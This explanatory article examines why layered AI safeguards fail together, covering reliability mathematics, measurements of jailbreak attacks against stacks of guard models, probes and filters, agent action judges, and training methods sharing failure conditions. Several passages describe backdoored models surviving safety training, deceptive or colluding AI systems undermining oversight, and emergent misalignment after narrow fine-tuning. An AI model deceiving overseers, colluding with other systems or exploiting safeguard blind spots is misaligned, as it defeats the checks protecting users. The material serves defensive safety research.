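# How separate AI safeguards come to fail together

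## What AI safeguards are and how they can fail together

An AI safeguard is any measure meant to stop an AI system from causing harm. The companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, rarely rely on just one. They train the model to refuse dangerous requests, screen its inputs and outputs with separate programs, watch accounts for signs of misuse, and test the model before release. Each measure is a layer, and the layers around one model (the protected model) form a stack. Any single layer lets some harmful requests through. Developers hope that other layers will catch what one misses, but this works only to the extent that the layers fail on different occasions.

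Engineers faced this problem long before AI. A backup pump is of little use if the same flood stops both pumps. Most terms for joint failure come from reliability engineering, the study of how and how often systems break down, and AI researchers have only recently begun to use them. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, knew of no earlier work devoted to identifying which AI safety techniques fail under the same conditions.

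### One request and the layers it meets

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for instructions to make a toxic gas. Usually, an input classifier scores the request before the protected model answers it, and blocks the request if the score is above a threshold. Many input classifiers are guard models, which are separate language models fine-tuned (trained further on a smaller, chosen set of examples) to label text as allowed or harmful. Lowering the threshold blocks more harmful requests, but also more legitimate ones, such as a chemistry student's question about toxic gases. Engineers call these mistaken blocks false refusals.

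If the request passes, it reaches the protected model, where the safeguard layer is trained refusal. A base model, trained only on a large general corpus, will continue almost any text. Developers train it further on examples and ratings until it declines certain requests. Refusal is a tendency of the same network that writes the answers, not a separate device.

An output classifier screens the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off. It can catch problems that the input classifier misses, because a harmless-looking question can still lead to a dangerous answer.

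The remaining layers are slower. Account monitoring software looks across many requests from one account for patterns that no single request shows, such as a dangerous question split into harmless-looking pieces. Human reviewers read the conversations that the software flags and decide whether to suspend the account. Both may act after the answer has gone out, so they do more to prevent repeated misuse than a first offense.

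*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) describes production systems with an input filter and a guard model, sometimes a probe (a small classifier that reads the protected model's internal activations instead of its text), and sometimes an intervention in how the model picks its words. The paper's own experiment used a stack of seven safeguards, including a guard model, two probes, a filter for text to which the protected model assigns low probability, and a fixed instruction that primes the model to refuse.

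Developers use other safeguards before a model reaches users. Evaluations test what a model can do and how often it complies with harmful requests. In red-teaming, people or other models try to make the system misbehave so that the developer can fix the problems they find. Isolated test environments are computer systems cut off from the internet and real services, where a model can attempt dangerous tasks without doing real damage.

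Developers use these tests to decide whether to release the model and what safeguards to put around it, but the tests don't block users' requests. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) similarly describes the developers' published safety frameworks as using evaluation results to refine the model and identify where it needs further controls. A mistake in an evaluation can affect every request after release, whereas a classifier's miss lets one request through.

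### Why developers stack layers

The general strategy is called defence in depth, and it is usually pictured as the Swiss cheese model. Each protection is a slice of cheese with holes in it, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Dung and Mai note that both Google DeepMind and OpenAI appeal to defence in depth when describing their approaches to safety.

Two layers fail independently if one failing on a request doesn't change the probability that the other fails. The probability that both fail is then the product of their separate failure probabilities. Dung and Mai compare a single technique that fails 1% of the time with ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the ten are independent, they all fail together once in ten billion cases. If they are perfectly correlated, they all fail together 10% of the time, ten times as often as the single technique.

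According to McDermid and colleagues, traditional safety engineering often aims for at most one dangerous failure per million operations or hours. A classifier that lets through one harmful request in ten falls far short of that. Six such classifiers together would let through one in a million if their failures were independent.

Assuming that layers fail independently, so that their failure rates can be multiplied, also greatly reduces the testing needed. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) reviewed decades of attempts to make software reliable by running several different versions at once. They calculate that a tester who wants 99% confidence that a system fails on no more than one demand in 10,000 must see about 46,000 demands in a row without a failure. With two layers assumed to be independent, the tester could instead show that each fails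 on no more than one demand in 100, which takes about 460 demands without a failure per layer, and multiply the two rates. That is about a fiftieth of the testing, but the reduction depends entirely on the assumption of independence. They warn that complete independence "rarely, if ever, occurs in practice".

### Two layers, one request

For two layers there is an exact formula, which Alotaibi and Ahmed set out for AI safeguards. Let p1 be the share of harmful requests that get past the first layer, p2 the share that get past the second, and ρ (rho) the correlation between their failures. Then, for the same requests,

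joint failure = p1·p2 + ρ·√(p1(1 − p1)·p2(1 − p2))

The first term is the product of the layers' failure rates, which would be the rate of joint failure if the layers failed independently. The second term corrects for failures that coincide. The formula holds whatever the reason they coincide, because each layer either fails on a request or does not.

If two layers each miss 10% of harmful requests, their joint failure rate is 0.01 + 0.09ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their failures. With ρ = 0, the pair lets through 1% of harmful requests. With ρ = 0.5, it lets through 5.5%, five and a half times as many. With ρ = 1, it lets through 10%, no better than one layer alone.

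Still, the second layer helps. At ρ = 0.5 it cuts the failure rate from 10% to 5.5%, so it stops 45% of what the first layer lets through. For two equally reliable layers, the gain from adding the second is (1 − ρ) times what it would be if they failed independently, and it vanishes only at ρ = 1. More generally, a second layer helps whenever it blocks anything that the first lets through. *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) describes software experiments in which separately written versions of a program had strongly correlated failures, yet the combined systems were much more reliable on average than single versions.

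Correlation can also be negative, in which case the pair lets through fewer requests than multiplying their failure rates would predict. For two layers that each fail on 10% of requests, the lowest possible ρ is about −0.11, where no request gets past both. Littlewood and Strigini consider negative correlation a better goal than independence. They propose pursuing it through "tailored diversity", which means making each layer strongest against whatever is most likely to get past the others. A developer who buys the two best classifiers may therefore do worse than one who buys the best and a weaker one with different blind spots.

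The formula has two limits. First, it describes two layers that examine the same input in parallel, whereas deployed layers usually run in sequence, and a layer that rewrites a prompt or adds text to it changes what the next layer receives. Second, ρ can reach 1 only if the two layers fail equally often. Suppose one layer misses 10% of harmful requests, the other misses 1%, and the weaker layer also misses every request that the stronger one misses. The overlap is then as large as possible, but ρ is only 0.30. Correlations from different pairs of safeguards, which researchers have only begun to measure, are therefore not directly comparable.

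### One shared cause

A correlation coefficient describes how often failures coincide, not why. The simplest reason is a common cause, which is one event, defect or decision that makes several layers fail. For example, if every classifier runs on the same server, a faulty update to that server could let requests through unscreened.

Suppose each layer again fails on 10% of harmful requests, and 2 of those 10 percentage points come from a cause that hits all layers at once. On the other 98% of requests, assume that the layers fail independently. Each must then fail on 0.08/0.98, or about 8.2%, of those requests to bring its total to 10%. The joint failure rates follow:

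- two layers: 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0816² ≈ 0.0265, or 2.65%
- three layers: 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0816³ ≈ 0.0205, or 2.05%

If the layers had failed independently, the rates would have been 1% for two layers and 0.1% for three. A fourth layer brings the rate to about 2.004%, and adding more can't take it below 2%, because every layer fails on the same 2% of requests. The six-layer stack that would have met the one-in-a-million target now fails 20,000 times as often as the target allows.

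In the two-layer formula, the shared cause in this example amounts to a correlation of only about 0.18, which many people would call weak. A developer who tested only two layers might dismiss it, and would then be very surprised by how little protection the third and fourth layers added.

The example also helps in deciding where to spend effort. Halving the failures specific to each layer lowers the two-layer failure rate from 2.65% to 2.16%, while halving the probability of the shared cause lowers it to 1.66%. The difference grows with more layers, because the shared cause soon accounts for nearly all the remaining failures.

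Engineers use the term common mode failure for cases where the parts also fail in the same manner. The vocabulary volume of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), an international standard for the electronics in cars, describes a system that compares two temperature sensors and treats a difference of 5 °C or more as a fault. If both sensors go wrong in the same direction by similar amounts, the difference stays small and the system detects nothing. The same problem can arise when one AI model is used to check another. McDermid and colleagues expect two "different" models with the same training data to have similar limitations, so agreement between them may be poor evidence that either is right.

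### Hard cases

Layers can also fail together because of case difficulty, meaning that some requests are hard for any safeguard, with no event or defect involved. A question on the border between industrial safety and weapons chemistry will be hard for a guard model, a trained refusal and a human reviewer, even if the three have nothing in common.

Littlewood and Strigini work through the mathematics for two intrusion detectors, programs that watch a computer network for break-ins. For one particular attack x, detector A has some probability θA(x) of missing it and detector B has some probability θB(x). Assume the best case, in which the two are independent on every single attack. The chance that both miss the next attack, whatever it turns out to be, is then

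Σ P(x)·θA(x)·θB(x) = QA·QB + cov(θA, θB)

where P(x) is the probability that the next attack is x, and QA and QB are the detectors' average miss rates. The covariance term is positive when the attacks that A tends to miss are also those that B tends to miss. So two detectors can be independent on each attack and still be correlated overall. In some experiments with diverse software, Littlewood and Strigini report, the covariance dwarfed the product.

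A made-up case shows how this differs from a shared cause. Let 90% of harmful requests be easy, so that each layer misses 5% of them, and let 10% be hard, so that each layer misses 55%. Each layer's average is again 10%. Two layers together now miss 3.25%, which is worse than in the shared-cause example. With more layers the order reverses:

| Number of layers | Independent | Shared cause of 2 points | Hard cases |
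|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.65% | 3.25% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.05% | 1.68% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 2.00% | 0.92% |
| 6 | 0.0001% | 2.00% | 0.28% |

Each extra layer stops a bit under half of the hard cases that got past the earlier ones. The share that gets through falls more slowly than it would if the layers failed independently, but it keeps falling as layers are added. A developer could not tell from measuring two layers whether the share would keep falling or level off.

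All of these percentages depend on the mix of requests, which attackers can influence. If they learn to send harder requests until half of all harmful traffic is hard, each layer in the made-up example misses 30% and the pair misses about 15%, even though the safeguards haven't changed. Some security engineers conclude that probability doesn't apply to deliberate attacks. Littlewood and Strigini disagree because the defender is still uncertain about what will arrive next and has to reason about it somehow. They recommend measuring each detector by category of attack, since a designer can't tell from a single average which detectors would make a good pair.

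### Cascades

In a cascade, one layer's failure causes the next to fail. For example, an account monitor might count how many of a user's requests the input classifier has flagged, and a review team might read only the accounts with the highest counts. If the classifier misses a certain kind of request, those requests don't add to the user's count, so they don't bring the account to the reviewers' attention. Against that kind of request, the three layers protect no better than the classifier alone.

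A cascading failure needs a different fix from a common cause failure. Here, repairing the classifier restores all three layers, as would having the monitor sample some unflagged traffic itself. With a common cause, every layer stays down until someone finds the source outside them. ISO defines a common cause failure as one that results directly from a single event or root cause, and a cascading failure as one that passes from one element to another. The standard adds that a cascade can itself be the root of a common cause failure. For example, if a crashed classifier also stopped the conversation logs, monitoring and review would both fail because they need the logs.

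A stack's exposure to each of these depends on the threat as well as on the layers. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of the thirteen root name servers that direct traffic on the internet, which are at sites far apart. The servers are close to independent against fire or flood. An intruder who must guess a separate password for each one faces roughly thirteen times the work of breaking into a single server. If all thirteen run software with the same hidden flaw, breaking into the rest takes minimal extra work. If a corrupted server can mislead the others, the intruder needs to corrupt only one.

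A cascade can also begin before release. If an evaluation underestimates what a model can do, the developer may reasonably decide not to add an output classifier, which could have blocked harmful outputs from the capabilities the evaluation missed.

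## Measuring whether safeguards fail on the same cases

The formula for two layers requires a value for ρ, the correlation between their failures. Alotaibi, Jabbar and colleagues (2026), in *Layered LLM Defenses as an Ensemble*, searched the literature on language-model safeguards up to February 2026 and found no study that reported one. They measured it themselves and concluded that every pair of safeguards they could test tended to fail together. Two of the four researchers, Alotaibi and Ahmed, later repeated the experiment with better controls and reached a more cautious conclusion.

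### What each layer bought

Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open chat model from 2023. Five were the guard model, the two probes, the likelihood filter and the refusal instruction. The sixth checks for unusual tokens (the word fragments a model reads). The seventh has the model answer several slightly altered copies of each request and returns an answer from the larger group, refusals or non-refusals.

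The researchers took 100 harmful behaviors that a model should not help with from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. For each safeguard and behavior, a program searched for an optimized request that got past the safeguard and drew a harmful answer. They ran the search three times with different random seeds, so each safeguard faced 300 attempts. An automated grader that was not used in the search classified which answers were harmful. The researchers also sent 100 harmless requests on matching topics to count false refusals.

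| Safeguard | Success of first attack | Success of second attack | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Refusal instruction | 75% | 7% | 39% |
| Early-layer probe | 75% | 21% | 15% |
| Token check | 74% | 24% | 8% |
| Middle-layer probe | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| Likelihood filter | 72% | 24% | 8% |
| Vote over altered copies | 65% | 19% | 20% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% | 26% |

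Against the first attack, the guard model provided nearly all the protection. The vote over altered copies helped a little, and the other five safeguards left the success rate within the margin of error for Vicuna with no safeguard.

The second attack found its requests by a different method and with about a thirtieth as many tries, so it did worse against everything except the guard model. Against the guard, it succeeded 19% of the time, compared with 3% for the first attack. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that four in five attempts still failed against the guard, but nearly four in five also failed against the bare model. Searches against a safeguard got more effort than searches against the bare model, so the guard may have helped more than the three-point difference in success rates suggests. The refusal instruction, which was useless against the first attack, was the most effective safeguard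 against the second.

Luo and Han (2026) also tested guard models on Vicuna in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*. One guard that screened outputs let through about 1% to 35% of single attempts, depending on the attack, and a second guard let through about 5% to 16%. The second guard did worse than the first against some attacks and better against others, so a developer who tests with only one attack could easily pick the wrong guard.

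### Three meanings of failing together

"Failing together" can mean different things, and Alotaibi and Ahmed measured three of them separately:

- Two safeguards are vulnerable on the same behaviors if, when an attacker takes on each one alone, the same behaviors get through.
- Two safeguards miss the same inputs if one particular request gets past both.
- An assembled stack fails on a behavior if an attacker who faces all the layers at once succeeds.

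Two safeguards can be vulnerable on the same behavior without ever missing the same input. For example, attackers might be able to beat both on requests about toxic gases, while each safeguard blocks every wording that beats the other. The two-layer formula is about inputs, so it doesn't apply directly to lists of behaviors compiled by attacking each layer separately.

Neither kind of overlap is enough to predict how the combined safeguards will perform. An attacker has to find a single wording that gets past every layer, which may be harder than beating any one of them. But the attacker can also adapt to the combination, and the layers can interfere with one another.

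### Two runs of the same attack

Alotaibi and Ahmed looked first at the behaviors, where correlations ranged from 0.488 to 0.646 among the fifteen pairs that didn't include the guard model. For two equally reliable layers, a correlation in that range would remove about half to two-thirds of the benefit of adding a second, independent layer.

Those numbers need a baseline, because the attack might succeed on the same behaviors whatever safeguard is present. The researchers got one by attacking the bare model in three runs and comparing the results. These runs had no safeguard, so any agreement between them had to come from the attack, the behaviors or the grader. The three pairwise correlations were 0.658, 0.637 and 0.564, with a mean of 0.620.

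Five of the fifteen pairs were above that mean and ten were below it. The largest excess was 0.026, while the control varied by 0.094. The 95% interval for a single pair was typically 0.343 wide.

The first version of the study had no such control. It reported correlations of 0.30 to 0.75 for fifteen pairs, which seemed to reflect the safeguards themselves. It also reused random numbers across searches. When two searches share random numbers and neither safeguard affects the search, the second repeats the first and produces the same list of failures. The revised study seeds every search separately.

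Even with that fixed, estimating the control precisely took several runs. After two runs, no pair exceeded it. The third run lowered it by 0.038, and five pairs then exceeded it.

The safeguards' correlations are far above 0, so this is not evidence that they fail independently. The control supports only the narrower claim that the experiment gives no sign of any two safeguards failing together more often than the attack repeats itself with no safeguard in place.

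Another possible explanation is that five of the six safeguards in these pairs barely changed the success rate. A safeguard that changes nothing fails whenever the attack would have beaten the bare model. Comparing two such safeguards is much the same as comparing two runs against the bare model, so we should expect a correlation near 0.62. The result is therefore weak evidence about pairs of safeguards that work, the pairs a developer would want to know about.

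The guard model did work, and its correlations with the other six were only 0.014 to 0.110. These low values are weak evidence of diversity, because the correlation between a layer that fails 3% of the time and one that fails 72% of the time can't exceed about 0.11. The guard's correlation with the likelihood filter was 0.110, so practically every behavior that got past the guard also got past the filter. With about three guard failures per run, though, that overlap could easily be chance.

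### How much case difficulty explains

Some behaviors are easier to elicit than others, so Alotaibi and Ahmed estimated in two ways how much of the correlation comes from case difficulty.

One estimate used the bare model's failure rate on each behavior as the measure of difficulty. After allowing for difficulty, the mean correlation of the fifteen pairs fell from 0.585 to 0.171, a drop of 71%. The other estimate used a statistical model in which each safeguard has a fixed strength, each behavior has a fixed difficulty, and failures are otherwise independent. In that model, difficulty alone would produce a correlation of 0.487, or 83% of the observed value, and the choice of behavior accounted for 69% of the variation in whether an attempt succeeded.

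These shares differ in other settings. Allowing for difficulty removed 48% of the correlation under the second attack, and 34% on Llama-2-7b-chat, another small model from 2023 that refuses much more readily. When an attack succeeds on most behaviors, as the first one did on Vicuna, the few behaviors it fails on tend to be the same every time, so difficulty explains a lot.

### The same inputs

For the second measurement, the researchers gathered the 800 final requests from all eight searches (one against each safeguard and one against the bare model) and sent every request to each safeguard and to the bare model.

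The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe had a correlation of exactly 1 because neither blocked any of the 800 requests. Both passed on whatever Vicuna answered, so their results were identical to each other's and to the bare model's. The correlation therefore doesn't show that these two quite different mechanisms have the same blind spots. Four of the seven safeguards changed almost nothing, while the guard model blocked 786 requests.

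The safeguards' correlations with the bare model largely predicted their correlations with each other. In the eighteen pairs where at most one safeguard alters how the answer is produced, the pair's correlation was within 0.040 of the lower of its two members' correlations with the bare model. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore recommend always including the bare model in such a test, because otherwise two safeguards that do nothing appear to share a serious weakness. They ran this part only once, so they could not estimate how much the results would vary between runs.

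### Attacking the whole stack

The easiest way to estimate a stack's strength is to reuse the tests of the individual layers and count the behaviors on which every layer failed. Alotaibi and Ahmed compared this overlap with the results of attacking the assembled layers. The first column of figures in the table is the product of the layers' separate failure rates, which would be the stack's failure rate if the layers failed independently.

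| Layers | Rates multiplied | Overlap of separate tests | Assembled layers | Strongest layer alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood filter and token check | 53% | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Two probes | 55% | 67% | 75% | 73% |
| Middle-layer probe and refusal instruction | 55% | 67% | 76% | 73% |
| Token check and vote over altered copies | 48% | 59% | 66% | 65% |
| Six layers, without the guard model | 14% | 47% | 57% | 65% |
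| All seven layers | 0.4% | 2% | 2% | 3% |

None of the four pairs did better than its stronger member. All six layers together beat the best single layer by 7 points, compared with the 17 points predicted from the overlap in their failures. Adding all six to the guard model made no detectable difference, but so few failures remained that the experiment was unlikely to detect one.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between the overlap and the assembled result to layers that interact. Their control suggests a simpler reason for much of it. Two runs against the bare model each succeed about 74% of the time, with a correlation of 0.62. By the two-layer formula, both succeed on about 67% of behaviors. So the overlap method would credit two useless safeguards with cutting attack success from 74% to 67%, which is about what it credited to the first three pairs. The search sometimes fails by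 bad luck, and the overlap method counts those failures as protection. Each added layer gives the search another chance to be unlucky.

The overlap overestimated how often attacks would get through in the first version of the study and underestimated it in the revision. In the first version, the overlap for the six layers without the guard was 19%, but an attack on the assembled layers failed on all 100 behaviors. In the revision, the assembled layers did worse than the overlap predicted. The revision changed how it seeded the searches and set the safeguards' thresholds, and it is hard to tell which change mattered. The Llama-2 results were consistent with the revision. The six assembled layers let through 6.3%, compared with a predicted 1.3% and 5.3% for the best single layer.

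### False refusals add up differently

A harmless request gets an answer only if every layer lets it through, so false refusals accumulate as layers are added. If the seven layers had refused harmless requests independently, together they would have refused 81%. When each layer was tested alone, 60% of the requests were refused by at least one layer, a lower total because the layers often refused the same requests. A layer whose blind spots differ from the others' may catch harmful requests that they miss, but it may also refuse harmless requests that they allow.

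The assembled stack refused 83%. It refused every harmless request that any single layer refused, plus another 23 that no layer refused alone. The likely reason is that two of the layers change what the model receives. The refusal instruction makes the model more likely to refuse, the vote over altered copies then runs on that model, and the probes read activations that both layers have affected. On a separate set of 400 harmless requests that tend to trigger refusals, the stack refused 398.

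The estimate from single layers therefore overstated both security and usefulness. The guard model alone would have given about the same protection against the first attack, with 26% false refusals.

### Rules and model judges

The other detailed measurement from 2026 concerns AI agents, which act through software tools and can do damage with a single command. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested five safeguards that check each proposed action before it runs. One was a set of 174 hand-written rules that look for patterns in the action's text, and the other four were general chat models instructed to act as judges. Yang collected 1,119 actions, of which 560 should be blocked. Nobody optimized the actions against the safeguards, so there is no randomness from a search to control for.

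The rules missed 13.4% of the dangerous actions and one judge missed 10.5%. If their failures were independent, both would have missed the same 1.4% of actions, and both actually missed 1.3%. Two judges that each missed 10.5% would both have missed 1.1% if their failures were independent, but they both missed 5.2%. The median correlation was 0.34 between pairs of judges and 0.002 between the rules and a judge.

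Yang translates such results into a number of equivalent independent layers:

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

where g is the geometric mean of the layers' separate miss rates. For the two judges, n = ln(0.052)/ln(0.105) ≈ 1.3, so the second judge added about a third of a layer. When Yang counted an action sent to a human for review as missed, all four judges together were worth 1.65 layers, and the rules plus one judge between 1.86 and 2.09. Using a judge from a different company made no clear difference.

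A layer's own accuracy was a poor guide to how much it added to the other layers. Yang gave the rules an extra pack aimed at cloud services, which cut their miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%. But the pack caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed, because judges already caught the relevant cases. *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (2026) cautions against selecting on correlation instead. It found that, among models used as monitors, average pairwise correlation barely predicted the gain from combining them, and more competent monitors made more similar errors.

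The rules' near-zero correlation may not hold generally. The actions came from Yang's own project, whose team had tuned the rules on one part of the collection and patched them after seeing another. On a third part, about cloud systems, the rules missed 53%. Yang also ran the safeguards on 558 risky code snippets from another team, and every layer missed most of them. On a scale where 0 means complete overlap and 1 means independence, the rules paired with a judge scored 0.43 to 0.49 on these snippets, compared with 0.86 to 1.10 on his own collection.

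Yang also tested whether he could claim independence outright, and he could not. He had set a limit in advance on how far apart the odds of failure could be. For three of the four pairs of rules and judge, too few actions got past both for any result to meet that limit. All four pairs met a looser limit, but so did a pair of judges that plainly failed together, so he rejected the looser limit.

His results also depended on how he counted actions sent to a human for review. One judge sent 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a human, far more than the others did. Whether these count as caught depends on a human being there to review them, and switching between counting them as caught and as missed reversed five of his conclusions.

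### The shared model as an explanation

Alotaibi and Ahmed had expected to find that their safeguards fail together because they all surround the same model. They reasoned that safety training mostly shapes the first few words of an answer, so layers that depend on the model could share a weak point. The first version of the study gave this as its conclusion, but the revision withdraws it because the data can be explained without it.

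The data don't rule it out either. The main calculation measures a behavior's difficulty by how often Vicuna complies without safeguards, which depends on Vicuna as well as on the behavior. If adjusting for difficulty removes most of the correlation, that fits equally well with some requests being hard for any safeguard and with every layer inheriting Vicuna's weaknesses. The correlation could also come from other sources, such as quirks in the wording of the benchmark's harmful and harmless requests, or grader errors that affect the results for all the safeguards.

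Yang's judges failed together even though each received only the text of the action, so safeguards can fail together without sharing a protected model. He scored an action as hard if other layers missed it. Difficulty explained 32% to 62% of the judges' excess joint failure, depending on which layers did the scoring and how he counted reviews. But if most of the scorers are chat models, a blind spot common to chat models will look like difficulty.

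An experiment to separate the two would have to change the underlying model and leave the safeguards alone. Alotaibi and Ahmed say that if the shared-model explanation is correct, training that makes a model's refusals hold beyond the first few words should lower the correlation between otherwise unchanged safeguards. Their comparison of Vicuna with Llama-2 can't test this because they retrained the probes for Llama-2, and the control on that model was too unstable, with values of 0.504, 0.237 and 0.171.

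The experiment would also need better safeguards and many more behaviors. Only one of the seven layers, the guard model, was strong against the first attack, so nobody has yet measured in this way how two strong layers fail together. At a failure rate of 3%, 100 behaviors give about three failures per run, and thirty failures would take about 1,000. The underlying model also has to be neither too weak nor too strict. Before the researchers added any safeguard, Llama-2 complied with only 15% of the attacks and refused half of the harmless requests, which left little to measure on either side. Testing the bare model on attacks and harmless requests first would reveal such a problem. Even with a suitable small model, the results might not hold for the much larger models that companies deploy, for their private safeguards, or for conversations longer than a single request.

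## Training methods that follow the same recipe

A developer who doubts one training method can add another, hoping it will correct what the first gets wrong. As with classifiers and probes, the second method adds little if it fails under the same conditions as the first. This could well happen, because many training methods that look different share most of their steps.

### The standard recipe

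Developers train most large language models in three stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text and acquires most of its abilities. In supervised fine-tuning, it trains on example answers that show the behavior developers want. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and their comparisons are used to train a reward model that can score any answer. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that score well.

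Newer methods often change only one part of this recipe. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces the human raters with a model that follows written principles. In weak-to-strong training, a less capable supervisor labels examples for a more capable model, and developers hope the stronger model will learn the intended behavior without copying the supervisor's mistakes. Both methods start from a pretrained model, adjust its weights in the same way as RLHF, and need someone or something that can tell a good answer from a bad one.

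Dung and Mai cite a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues in which several of these methods failed together. The model had a backdoor, meaning it misbehaved only when its prompt contained a certain trigger. Fine-tuning on good examples, RLHF and adversarial training (training on inputs chosen to provoke misbehavior) did not remove the backdoor, even in combination. This is probably because training corrects only the behavior that occurs during it, and none of the three methods reliably produced the trigger.

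A wide search for new methods may not bring much variety either. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI agents proposed 1,601 methods for correcting known faults in models. For each fault, most of the methods took the approach that dominates the published research. Of the methods against sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), 98% trained the model on its own corrected answers. Of those against power seeking, 95% trained it on pairs of better and worse answers. The approach varied from fault to fault, but redundancy requires several approaches to the same one.

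### Seven methods and seven conditions

Dung and Mai published their analysis as a preprint in October 2025 and in conference proceedings in July 2026. They compare seven methods for making AI systems safe, leaving out monitoring and testing. For each method, they ask under which conditions it has a non-negligible chance of failing. They chose conditions general enough to affect quite different methods.

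Three of the methods are RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong training. The other four depart further from the recipe:

- In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, and training rewards the winner.
- Representation engineering finds the patterns in a model's internal activations that go with a concept such as honesty, then strengthens or weakens them.
- In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into easier ones for weaker AI systems, trains a stronger system on the combined result, and repeats the process.
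- Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain observations and answer questions, with stated uncertainty, but would not pursue goals in the world.

The seven conditions are:

- Cost: developers can't or won't accept what the method costs them, usually in performance.
- Capability jumps: AI abilities become extreme or advance in sudden leaps.
- Deception: early in training, models develop a strong tendency to pretend that they share human goals.
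- Collusion: AI systems cooperate to undermine a method that uses one of them to check another.
- Emergent misalignment: fine-tuning on a narrow harmful task makes a model misbehave in many unrelated areas.
- Hard checking: judging an answer is not much easier than producing one.
- Bad generalization: the lessons of safety training carry over to new situations in dangerous ways.

In the table, "yes" means that Dung and Mai consider the method vulnerable to the condition.

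| Method | Cost | Capability jumps | Deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard checking | Bad generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| RLAIF | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong training | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
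| Scientist AI | yes | unclear | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

RLAIF and weak-to-strong training have identical rows in the table, and RLHF differs from them only on collusion, because its feedback comes from people. All three methods are vulnerable to the same five conditions, so a developer who used all three would have no method that Dung and Mai expect to hold up under any of those conditions.

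Scientist AI and iterated amplification avoid most of these conditions because they don't follow the recipe. Both are costly, and Dung and Mai doubt that private companies will pay for them. Bad generalization affects all seven methods except Scientist AI, which aims to build a system without goals of its own rather than relying on training one to behave well.

### Pairing debate with representation engineering

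Dung and Mai recommend research on combining two of the cheaper methods, debate and representation engineering. Five conditions could make debate fail and two could make representation engineering fail, but the only one they share is bad generalization. If debate works, each system has an incentive to expose the other's dishonesty, which protects against deception. Representation engineering doesn't depend on a judge who can follow the argument, and it could counter emergent misalignment by acting on the internal patterns that accompany it.

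Adding representation engineering to RLHF would also help, but both are vulnerable to deception and bad generalization. Pairing representation engineering with debate instead removes deception as a shared weakness, but not bad generalization.

Going by the table alone, Scientist AI and representation engineering make an even better pair because they have no condition in common. But cost determines whether developers use a method at all, and if they won't pay for Scientist AI, representation engineering is left alone with its two weaknesses. The other six conditions affect whether a method works once it is in use.

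The recommended pair also has a practical problem. Developers can apply representation engineering to existing models, but debate was originally conceived for systems that learn their abilities and good behavior in the same process. Dung and Mai knew of no highly capable general system trained with debate. They leave open whether adding a small amount of debate training to the usual recipe could prevent early deception. If the deception began in pretraining, a debate stage added afterwards would have to undo it.

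### How much weight the table can bear

Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and its entries are judgments, not measurements. Their table sometimes contradicts the accompanying text. The table lists iterated amplification as safe from deception and collusion, but in the text they argue that the AI systems working on different subtasks could deceive and collude. Changing those two entries would raise the number of conditions the method is listed as vulnerable to from two to four. The table lists Scientist AI as "unclear" under capability jumps, but in the text they conclude that it is vulnerable, since even a system without goals could manipulate people or serve someone who misuses it. The summary of representation engineering omits bad generalization, which they call a key failure mode in the detailed discussion.

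These corrections make the costly alternatives look less safe, but they don't change the overlap between RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong training, which is the best-supported part of the analysis.

A "yes" can also mean different kinds of weakness. Dung and Mai count RLHF as vulnerable to emergent misalignment because it doesn't prevent the problem, though it may not cause it. They count weak-to-strong training as vulnerable to capability jumps because the method would stop working if the supervisor fell too far behind the model. The conditions also overlap. A model that behaves honestly only during training is an example of bad generalization and possibly of deception, so two methods that share both conditions may share only one problem, counted twice.

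The number of conditions two methods share is a poor guide to how likely they are to fail together. Suppose two methods share five conditions, each of which would defeat both and has an independent 1% chance of arising. The chance that at least one arises is about 5%. Another pair shares only one such condition, but it has a 20% chance of arising. The second pair is about four times as likely to fail from a shared cause, though it looks much better in the table. Debate and representation engineering share only one condition, bad generalization, but it may be among the more likely ones.

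After the online magazine Foom published an interview with Dung about the preprint, a reader on the forum LessWrong objected that studying correlations is pointless against an intelligent adversary, who can cause normally unrelated failures at the same time. The article's author accepted the criticism. A blog post, *The solution to alignment is many not one* (2023), had already raised this possibility and replied that a misaligned system would not know exactly which techniques its developers had put in place. That reply is weaker for techniques that developers describe publicly, since models learn from public text. The objection is strongest for the deception column, because a capable deceptive model could deliberately bring about some of the other conditions. Deception may therefore be a bigger risk than a single column suggests.

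### One training fault, many behaviors

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) tested emergent misalignment directly in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers, such as praise for Nazi ideology or advice to break the law, to 20% of a selected set of unrelated questions, while the original model gave none. On a broader set of 48 questions, the fine-tuned model's rate was 6%.

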